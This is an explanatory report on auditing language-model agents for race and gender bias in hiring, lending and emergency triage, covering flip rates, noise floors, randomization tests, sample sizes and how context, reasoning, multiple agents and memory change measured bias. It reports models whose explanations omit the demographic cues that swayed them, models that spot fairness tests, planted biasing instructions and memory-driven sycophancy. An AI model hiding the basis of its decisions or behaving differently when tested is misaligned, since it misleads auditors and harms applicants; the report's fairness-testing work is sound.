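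Only the name should differ between copies, because other wording can also affect the result. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five language models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. But the versions also described the applicant differently, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, the researchers varied the description separately from the name, title and pronouns. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when they were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter. For GPT-4o-mini they made no significant difference, and the description accounted for the whole gap.

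Testing each version of an application in a separate session also matters, because a side-by-side comparison of identical applications reveals little about how an agent treats real ones. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed models four copies of the same profile side by side and asked for a ranking, with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness in particular. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

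### What to measure

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) introduced two measures that AgentFairBench adapts. The study tested 18 language models that grade call-centre workers. It used 3,000 real transcripts and compared pairs of copies that differed in details such as the worker's name, past scores or level of politeness. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the decision changed, ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across the models. The score difference is the average distance between the two copies' scores, and it can reveal a penalty too small to change the decision.

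These definitions are simple when each case has only two copies, but with six, the result depends on how the tester combines them. Suppose six copies of one application score 68, 70, 70, 71, 72 and 74, and the agent advances all but the lowest. The rejected copy appears in five of the 15 possible pairs, so the average flip rate over pairs is 33%. If a flip instead means any lack of unanimity among the six decisions, the case's flip rate is 100%. The score difference also depends on the method used. It averages 2.5 points over the 15 pairs, but the spread from lowest to highest is 6.

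Morla and colleagues compare each group with a chosen baseline to get their main flip rate, which they call the pairwise flip rate. For scores they use the spread across all six copies. They also report two gaps between groups:

- **Action rates.** This is the difference between the groups' selection rates. Unlike the flip rate, it has a direction, so opposite flips cancel.
- **Requests for information.** This is the difference in how often the agent asks for more evidence before deciding. An agent that advances both groups equally could still ask one of them for extra references more often, which would cost those applicants time.

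Gao and colleagues' results show why a tester needs both the flip rate and the action-rate gap. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in a Black or White name. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, made different decisions on 3,643 pairs, a flip rate of 15.2%. Yet the action-rate gap was only 3.0 points, in favour of Black names, because most of the flips cancelled out. Some of the flips may have been unrelated to race.

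### The noise floor must match the number of groups

The noise floor, the variation between identical runs, can be high. When Morla and colleagues resubmitted unchanged cases to three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku gave exactly the same score only 35% of the time, Sonnet 45% and Fable 56%. They also ran Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness. It repeated its score 97% of the time, but identical requests still sometimes led to different actions. Testers therefore have to measure the noise floor, because they can't rely on any setting to remove it.

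Submitting one copy twice and recording the difference doesn't give a fair baseline for the spread across the six named copies. Six numbers usually spread further apart than two, whatever they represent, so the names could seem to matter even if they had no effect. For example, two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, but the highest of six fair dice exceeds the lowest by an average of 4.1.

Morla and colleagues prove the general result. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at or below x. A point x lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k scores are at or below it or all k are above it. Adding up the probability of being in between over every possible x gives the average spread:

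E[spread of k scores] = ∫ [ 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k ] dx

For noise that follows a bell curve, this works out as follows:

| Number of scores | Average spread, in standard deviations of the noise | Relative to two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 |

If an agent ignores names completely but its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, two runs of the same copy will differ by 3.4 points on average. The highest and lowest scores among six copies with different names will differ by 7.6 points on average. A tester who divides 7.6 by 3.4 gets about 2.2 and may wrongly report that the disparity is more than twice the noise.

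Morla and colleagues made this mistake themselves in an earlier draft of their paper, where they reported a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial disparity. In their later data, 32 of 40 results exceeded the noise floor under the faulty comparison, but only 10 did under the corrected one.

For yes-or-no decisions, the flip rate also rises with the number of copies if a flip means any disagreement among them. When the agent advances a case with probability p on each run, the chance that k runs are not unanimous is 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, that is 18% for two runs and 47% for six, so the six-copy figure is 2.6 times as large even if names have no effect. The pairwise flip rate avoids this problem because it always compares decisions two at a time.

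The remedy is to build the noise floor from six draws as well. A tester could submit one unchanged copy six times and measure the spread of its scores. Morla and colleagues make fewer calls by submitting each copy two or three times and simulating the rest. They subtract each copy's average score from its repeated scores, which leaves only the noise, and convert the remainders to a common scale so that they can pool them across cases. They then draw six remainders at random, rescale them to match how noisy the case is, and record the spread. They repeat this many times, and the average spread is the noise floor. The result to report is the observed spread divided by the noise floor. A ratio near 1 means that changing the names spread the scores no further than noise would.

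This ratio is misleadingly large when the model's output hardly varies, because it divides by a noise floor close to zero. One Llama result in hiring has a ratio of 17.24, although its six copies span only 1.23 points on a 100-point scale.

### The within-set randomization test

The spread also cannot show whether the same group consistently scores lowest, because six scores could be far apart in every case with a different group at the bottom each time. Morla and colleagues use a randomization test to look for a consistent pattern.

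If names have no effect, any of the six scores in a matched set could equally well have gone to any of the six names. The test therefore shuffles the group labels within each set and recalculates the result 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of all results, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

Suppose, for example, that there are two groups and group B's copy scores lower than group A's in all ten cases. If the labels were interchangeable, either copy would be equally likely to score lower in each case, and all ten would point in the same direction only 2 times in 1,024. The test does not assume that noise follows a bell curve or that every case is equally noisy. It shuffles labels only within each set because a strong candidate will score higher than a weak one under any name, and mixing their scores would make a small effect of names hard to detect among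 large differences in merit.

Morla and colleagues average each group's scores over all the cases and use the distance between the highest and lowest group averages as the test statistic. Shuffling the labels changes this distance, which is large only when some group does consistently better or worse than another. The score spread can't be the statistic because shuffling never changes it. With scores of 68, 70, 70, 71, 72 and 74, a shuffle changes which name goes with 68, but the lowest score is still 68 and the highest is still 74. The p-value is therefore always 1, however biased the agent is.

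A significant result shows that the labels matter, but not which group is at a disadvantage. If a tester then picks out the lowest of six groups, the p-value does not apply to that second judgement.

### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from Haiku, Sonnet, Fable and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried five sets of instructions. One asked for a direct decision, and another added extra text to that request to check whether prompt length mattered. The other three asked the model to reason step by step, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether to get more information before deciding. Haiku and Llama received all five in all three domains, while the reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only direct decisions and the imagined debate in hiring. That makes 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions,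 which the paper calls cells.

With 34 tests at the usual 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, four cells remained significant. All four were in hiring:

| Model and instructions | Adjusted p-value | Spread relative to noise floor | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, direct decision | 0.003 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
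| Llama 3.1 8B, direct decision | 0.005 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Fable, imagined debate | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet, imagined debate | 0.042 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In all four, the names coded as white and male had the lowest average score. The highest and lowest groups differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, too little to exceed the noise floor. Only Sonnet's direct decisions failed the four-fifths rule. Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the white-male copies and 64.6% of the black-female ones.

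Two other cells, both from Llama, had spreads reliably above the noise floor, but the groups showed no consistent order in the randomization test. A report based only on the spread would have listed these two as disparities and missed the four above.

The direction of the effect is uncertain. Two results for Haiku fell just short of significance. White-male names were lowest in one and black-male names in the other, where the gap of 4.5 points between group averages was the largest in the study. However, when Morla and colleagues analysed the original and added profiles in the hiring set separately, white-male names came last in both halves, which would happen by chance about once in 36 times.

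Lending and triage produced no significant results, but this is limited evidence of equal treatment. Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loan applications and escalated only 19% of the borderline patients, which left little room for a name to change the decision. The clinician who reviewed the triage cases also objected to the yes-or-no format, because triage ranks patients by urgency and does not turn them away. Llama's lending results are more informative because it approved 56% of the borderline loans and still showed no significant effect.

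In eleven cells, the six copies varied reliably less than the estimated noise, which should not happen if copies and repeats vary in the same way. The cause is unknown, but it may be that some repeats came from runs two months apart, so any drift in the model between June and August would count as noise. A tester can avoid this by submitting copies and repeats during the same period.

### What the names and prompts leave out

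Although the benchmark's title refers to agents, each decision comes from a single call to a model. In the debate condition, one model writes both sides in a single response. In the information condition, the model can request a reference check, but no tool runs, so it decides on the same evidence either way. The benchmark cannot measure what happens when an agent searches the web, reads the results and lets an early impression influence later steps.

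Names also signal more than race and sex. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what they inferred from each name alone. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also judged the Black-coded names to be of lower social class in 56% of ratings, compared with none for the White-coded names. They judged people with the Hispanic-coded names to be born abroad in 95% of ratings. A model that scores those names differently could be responding to any of these associations. For an employer, this matters more for explaining a disparity than for detecting one, because real applicants with those names would face all the same associations.

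The small number of names and cases is a more serious weakness. With five names per group, one unusual name can affect the average. In one hiring cell, removing a single name changed the average score spread by 3.3 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran took twelve profiles per domain from AgentFairBench's public release, used 40 names across White, Black, Hispanic and Asian groups, and sent 40,726 requests to five newer models. They asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. The models rated profiles with Black-coded names about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale than those with White-coded names. These results don't flatly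 contradict AgentFairBench's, because none of the four hiring effects was significant on the benchmark's original twelve hiring profiles either.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect disparities by adding artificial ones to the triage rankings. It estimated an artificial gap of 0.50 rank positions at 0.48. Gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 were too small to distinguish reliably from zero, so a non-significant result in triage doesn't rule out effects of that size.

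The larger study by Gao and colleagues suggests that the direction of any effect depends on the model's age. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Among the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. A preference can also depend on what the model is asked. Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for the male versions of their résumés, while most of the newer models in Gao's study called back women more often. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so an employer can't predict from either result what its own agent will do and has to test the output it plans to use.

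### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases a test needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For scores, Morla and colleagues simulated their randomization test with one of the six groups at a disadvantage. They measured the disadvantage in standard deviations of the noise, so if the noise in an agent's scores has a standard deviation of 4 points, an effect of 0.5 is 2 points.

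| Cases | Submissions of each copy | Total runs with six groups | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 144 | 77% | 33% |
| 12 | 3 | 216 | 92% | 48% |
| 24 | 2 | 288 | 98% | 66% |
| 50 | 2 | 600 | over 98% | 97% |
| 36 | 3 | 648 | over 98% | 97% |

They recommend 36 cases with three submissions each, because the third submission also gives a better estimate of the noise for nearly the same number of runs. By this standard, their own hiring test, with 24 cases and two submissions each, had only a 66% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5.

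Yes-or-no decisions need many more cases, because most pairs agree and contribute nothing to the comparison. The usual method for paired decisions is McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs that disagree. If b is the number in which only A's copy advances and c the number in which only B's does, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs in which only the White name received a callback and 443 in which only the Black name did. These counts give a statistic of about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

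The number of pairs needed follows from the flip rate f and the gap g between the groups' action rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is roughly √(f/n) for n pairs when the gap is small. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 × f / g²

If 10% of pairs flip, a tester needs about 310 pairs to detect a 5-point gap, 1,960 for 2 points and 7,840 for 1 point. Noise increases the number needed because random flips raise the share of pairs that flip without widening the gap. Submitting each copy more than once and averaging the results would reduce the noise. But once a pilot has measured the noise floor, the tester usually gains more by using extra runs to test new cases, which also reduces the influence of any one unusual application.

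### Choosing cases actively

Running this many tests is affordable when each one takes a single call to a cheap model. Morla and colleagues put the cost of a 1,080-call run on Haiku at about $2.20. An agent that performs several searches for each application could cost far more, and an outside auditor may face a limit on requests. Active auditing needs fewer cases because it chooses each batch based on the results so far.

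Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), which estimates the gap between groups in a system's scores. BAFA first sends the system a small, balanced sample of cases. It then trains two small language models that both reproduce the scores received so far, but one makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. These two gaps are the ends of the range of plausible values. BAFA next queries the cases that the two models score most differently, because those answers should narrow the range fastest, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

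BAFA saves the most queries when the auditor wants a precise estimate. In a test on a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, BAFA estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced by group. For an error of 0.05, the figures were 80 and 452. The second test, which is closer to hiring, used GPT-4.1-mini to infer people's occupations from short biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748 for an error of 0.02, and 148 instead of 212 for an error of 0.05. However, it was less accurate than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries.

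BAFA estimates the difference between groups in how accurately a system ranks people, not flip rates. Ranking accuracy here is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The method needs repeated model training on a graphics processor and a pool of real cases with known groups and correct answers, which an employer may not have. When the small models differ greatly from the audited system, as they did for GPT-4.1-mini, the range is only a rough guide to the error. Hartmann and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other measures but did not test it on them. For now, it suits an auditor with good labelled data and expensive queries better than an employer testing whether its own agent reacts to names.

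### A test plan for the hiring agent

Suppose the employer in the running example wants to know, before launch, whether names from group B reduce an applicant's chances. It decides that it must be able to detect a gap as small as 2 points, which would mean 100 fewer interviews a day for group B's 5,000 daily applicants. In a pilot with 100 applications, the agent changes its decision on 8% of identical resubmissions. Names may cause some additional flips, so the employer plans for a flip rate of 10%. The formula gives 1,960 cases, which the employer rounds up to 2,000.

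The employer draws the cases at random from past applications and removes names, photographs, addresses and anything else that directly reveals a group. Choosing mostly borderline applications would make flips more common, but it would overstate the effect on ordinary applicants unless the employer reweighted the results. The employer prepares 100 names for each group and asks a panel of people what each name suggests, so that it can match the two lists as closely as possible on perceived class and familiarity. Each name appears on 20 cases.

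Each case goes to the agent four times, twice with a name from A and twice with a name from B, in random order over the same few days. The resulting 8,000 runs are fewer than the agent will make in a normal day. The employer tests the complete agent with its final instructions and tools, because a simpler version may behave differently. Before looking at any results, the employer records that the main measure will be the gap in advancement rates on the first submission of each copy, and that scores and requests for information will be secondary measures.

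The employer can also use the repeated A copies to check the method. It takes the two submissions of each A copy, labels one of them "B" at random, and runs the analysis many times with new random labels. The analysis should find a significant gap in no more than about 5% of these trials. The employer then changes about one in 22 of the "B" advances to rejections, which creates a 2-point gap if the agent advances 44% of applicants. The analysis should now find a significant gap in about 80% of trials. If it finds one less often, the employer needs more cases.

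Suppose the first submissions come out like this:

| | B copy advanced | B copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A copy advanced** | 785 | 125 |
| **A copy rejected** | 65 | 1,025 |

The decisions differ in 190 of the 2,000 sets, a flip rate of 9.5%, which is only slightly above the 8% noise floor. Comparing only those two rates could lead an employer to underestimate the effect of names, because the flips more often favor the A copies. The agent advanced 45.5% of the A copies and 42.5% of the B copies, a gap of 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 4.3. McNemar's statistic is 59² / 190, or about 18, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. At full volume, group B would lose about 150 interviews a day because of the agent's reaction to names.

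If there had instead been 80 flips in each direction, the 95% interval would have run from about −1.2 to 1.2 points. The employer could then have ruled out an average effect of 2 points for these names and this version of the agent, which is more useful than reporting that the result was not significant.

With only two groups, the score spread is the difference between the two copies' scores, so a noise floor built from two runs is correct. If the employer also wanted to compare six combinations of race and sex, it would need six copies of each case, a noise floor built from six runs, and a correction for the number of comparisons.

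A 3-point reaction to names would leave most of the agent's 12-point gap unexplained. The employer can use the same method to look for other causes. To test its suspicion about career breaks, it would keep the name fixed and make two copies of each application, one with continuous employment and one with a year's gap. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found their highest flip rates, up to 16.4%, when they added information about a worker's past performance, so a model can react more to other details than to a name. If the career-break copies advance less often, the effect on group B depends on how common such breaks are among the actual applicants.

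## Do the results of simple tests hold for agents with tools, context and other agents?

Most published tests give a model a short, tidy case and record one decision. Morla and colleagues, for example, tested without tools or document retrieval. Such results are a poor guide to what a full agent will do. Researchers have changed a model's measured bias by adding a company description, rewording a job advertisement, asking for step-by-step reasoning and having several models confer. Some of these changes reduced the disparity and others increased it, so an employer can't rule out that a full agent is more biased than a simple test shows.

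### Adding realistic context

The clearest evidence comes from hiring. Earlier studies had found that telling a model to ignore race and gender was enough to remove measurable bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests and then made them more realistic. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, added names chosen to suggest the applicant's race (Black or White) and gender, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

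In the simple version, interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. With 5,000 applicants a day in each group, the gap would grow from 100 interviews a day to 550. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

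The gaps always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Gao and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in most newer models. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size.

Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before deciding removed the measured gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer that tested the agent with the reasoning step, but added the 10% limit only in deployment, would have approved an agent that was biased in use.

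Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed that demographic signals affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in a current agent. The experiment still shows that an anti-bias instruction can work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one with the same model and résumés.

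### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and used the scaled difference between the averages as a direction that represents race or gender. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

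v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction with length 1, v·u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages were 2 and 6, every activation would move to position 4 along u, and the rest of its content would stay the same.

This reduced the gaps in the four open-weight models to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

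An employer can use the method only if the employer or its supplier can access the model's internals. The researchers tested it only for Black and White applicants and for men and women. The method also might not affect a penalty on career breaks, because a model can apply that penalty without representing the applicant's group.

### The wording of advertisements and résumés

A test that changes only the applicant's name keeps the job advertisement fixed, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the advertisement. They asked six small open-weight models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates who had identical qualifications and a stated gender or race.

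For gender, they compared 20 advertisements that used words such as "competitive" with 20 that used words such as "collaborative". Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the collaborative ones, a significant difference. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not significant. Women therefore scored 0.13 points below men for the competitive advertisements and 0.42 points above them for the collaborative ones. But the two sets also advertised different kinds of job, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator. The pattern remained when the researchers hid the job titles, though the descriptions may still have revealed the kind of work.

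The race experiment avoided this problem by using two advertisements for each job title. One used inclusive language, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite hiring associates with exclusion.

| Candidate's stated race or ethnicity | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
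| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings. Non-White candidates' scores fell further than White candidates' scores under the exclusionary wording, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty on non-White candidates, but this mostly removed the lead those groups had under the inclusive wording. An employer using the same model can therefore get a racial gap of more than a point for one advertisement and almost none for another.

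The style of the résumé matters too. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models write new opening summaries for 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools were common. A model then chose the stronger of its own summary and the human one. After adjustment for measurable features of the writing, the larger models preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means choosing the model's summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Three models also preferred their own summaries in cases where human judges thought the human-written ones were better.

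The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with four places for five human-written and five AI-written résumés. Candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. A model's bias towards its own text may not fully explain this, since GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Some models may simply favour the style of AI-written prose.

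This preference is not in itself discrimination against a protected group, but it could cause disparate impact if the groups use AI tools at different rates. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B polish their résumés with the agent's model, and the agent advances 56% of polished applications and 40% of the others. It would advance 49.6% of A and 46.4% of B, or 160 fewer people from B each day. A name-swap test would miss this gap, as it would miss the penalty on career breaks.

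Telling the models to ignore who or what wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 61 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two much smaller models and taking a majority vote reduced these preferences further, to 30 and 23. But the two small models can outvote the large one, so an employer would have to check that the panel still selects good candidates.

### Changing the instructions in emergency triage

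*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested how much the instructions matter when models triage emergency patients. It used 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions built from the records of a Boston emergency department. The descriptions in each pair differed in the patient's gender and invented first name. Five models assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent) under four prompts: an ordinary request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, an instruction to ignore demographics, and a "blind" version that left out name, age and gender. The study included 374,275 evaluations.

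The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the two copies received different urgency levels:

| Model | Ordinary | Step by step | Told to ignore demographics | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 57.5 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7 | 46.9 | 34.3 | 13.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8 | 63.9 | 48.9 | 63.5 |

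Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender because their flip rates under the ordinary prompt exceed 5%, a threshold chosen in advance. The blind column is a reason to doubt this conclusion, because the blind flip rate for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron is about as high as the ordinary one or higher. The two copies contain the same clinical text once name, age and gender are removed, so any flips in that column should be noise. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%.

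The direction of the flips is better evidence. Under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek gave the female copy the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male copy, a difference of about 4.4 pairs in every 100. The ratio fell to 1.00 in the blind version, as one would expect if the gender signal had caused the imbalance. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men.

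Step-by-step reasoning roughly doubled DeepSeek's net disadvantage to women, to about 8.6 in every 100 pairs. The ratio fell to 1.35, but the model now changed its decision in 57.5% of pairs. In one of Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, reasoning had instead removed the gap. A tester therefore needs to measure the noise floor and the gap again for each prompt.

These experiments measure how models respond to short written descriptions, while a triage nurse can also see how a patient looks, breathes and walks. A hospital agent might have more information than these descriptions provide, or it might get its information from a nurse's notes that are already biased.

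### When several models decide together

Some agents pass a case between several models, or have them discuss it until they agree. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a group's bias can be predicted from its members. Ten models were combined into 20 groups of three. Twelve groups used 488 records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and eight used 763 records to predict credit risk. In one format, the models discussed the case together. In the other, each model wrote a draft and revised it after reading the others' drafts. Discussion lasted up to five rounds and normally ended in agreement.

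The researchers highlight three groups from the income task. The figures are differences in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points:

| Models in the group | Each model alone | Shared discussion | Revised drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

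The first group had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. Across all the groups, discussion reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task, relative to a single member. But in the worst 5% of comparisons the gap grew by at least 38% and 45% respectively, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled.

Some of this variation is probably chance. With 488 people, about a third of them women, the standard error of an accuracy gap is between 3 and 4 points. Comparing systems on the same people reduces the error somewhat, but the first group's increase of about 2 points is still weak evidence. Proportional changes also become very large when the single model's gap is close to zero. In addition, single models were prompted to answer without giving reasons, while the groups gave reasons in their discussion. The reasoning may have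 caused some of the change that the researchers attribute to interaction.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had more control over the source of the bias because they planted it. Their systems predicted whether students would pass or fail, using records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. Hidden instructions told one or more of the models to favour women, or men, in borderline cases. The researchers measured how far this moved the predictions:

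shift = (b_f − r_f) + (r_d − b_d)

In this formula, b is a group's predicted failure rate without the hidden instruction, r is the rate with it, and f and d stand for the favoured and disfavoured groups. If the instruction cut women's predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raised men's from 35% to 40%, the shift would be 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

The most complex system combined a conventional statistical predictor with three models: one that explained patterns in the data, one that made a prediction, and one that acted as judge. The system used the statistical result if the predicting model agreed with it, and otherwise the judge decided. When only the predicting model had a hidden instruction to favour women, this design reduced the effect of its bias by an average of 74% compared with a simpler system that lacked the statistical predictor and judge. The protection weakened when all three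 models had the hidden instruction, because there were more disagreements and the judge was biased too.

Wu and colleagues say that bias in several models can add up to more than the sum of its parts. Their mathematics results for this system, with instructions to favour women, support that for only two of the five models:

| Model | Sum of the three separate shifts | Shift with all three biased |
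|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The excess is clearly larger than the reported margins of error only for Gemini-3. More generally, biasing all three models had a greater effect than biasing any one of them alone.

According to both studies, testing the members separately is not enough. Their results seem to conflict on the effect of combining models, which Madigan and colleagues found was usually a slight improvement and Wu and colleagues found was usually a larger bias. This may be because Madigan and colleagues mixed different models, whose errors could partly cancel out, while Wu and colleagues gave every role the same model and, in the worst cases, the same bias. An employer that builds a hiring agent from one model with one set of shared instructions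 is closer to Wu and colleagues' design, so it shouldn't count on discussion to correct the bias.

### Retrieved documents and memory

An agent that searches for information can treat two applicants differently before it judges them. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examined systems that look up documents and pass them to a small language model with the question. Changing a demographic detail in the question caused a fairness violation at the search stage in 28.52% of cases, most often when the detail was race. A test that supplies the same documents for every version of the question would miss these violations.

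An agent's searches can also favour some people even when the agent does not react to their group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "retrieval bias" for the tendency of search systems to return material that is recent, well documented and in a widely used language. A hiring agent might find many pages about one applicant's years at a multinational company and nothing about another's at a small family firm.

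The same work describes "memory bias", in which an agent draws a mistaken conclusion about someone, such as "likely low income", and carries it into every later interaction. No official record contains the conclusion, so a request to correct the person's records would not change it.

Even accurate memories can distort an agent's work. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested personal agents that store facts about their users. Switching memory on raised the failure rate on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%. The agents also chose wrong settings more often when calling tools. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), stored facts about the user changed models' answers to questions about other people's emotions, in ways that favoured privileged users over disadvantaged ones. Neither experiment involved hiring, but a hiring agent that remembers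 a recruiter's past choices could apply them to jobs where they aren't relevant, and a test with an empty memory would not detect this.

*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes two possible safeguards. One is a permanent instruction to ignore stereotypes, a kind of measure that failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests. The other is a second model that checks each retrieved memory and attaches a warning if it finds a bias. This second model would also need testing.

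### Small decisions that nobody thinks to test

Agents make many choices on the way to a result, such as whether to phone someone or send a form. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched for disparities in these everyday choices. They generated situations, each with two reasonable options, from a US government survey of how people spend their time. They compared groups that differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. GPT-5.4 played 20 characters from each group and chose an option as each one.

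The researchers collected 506 situations with a statistically significant difference between groups. In one, 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with 100% of the characters of every other ideology. They reran 306 of the situations, and the order of the groups was the same in 93% of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94% on Qwen3.8-Max.

These numbers do not measure how common such disparities are, because the researchers kept generating new situations when the first ones showed no difference. The models also played members of a group, whereas a hiring agent makes decisions about people in that group. The results are most relevant to assistants that act for a user and guess that user's preferences. For hiring, testers could use the results to choose which intermediate decisions to test, such as whether the agent contacts applicants by telephone or through an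 online form.

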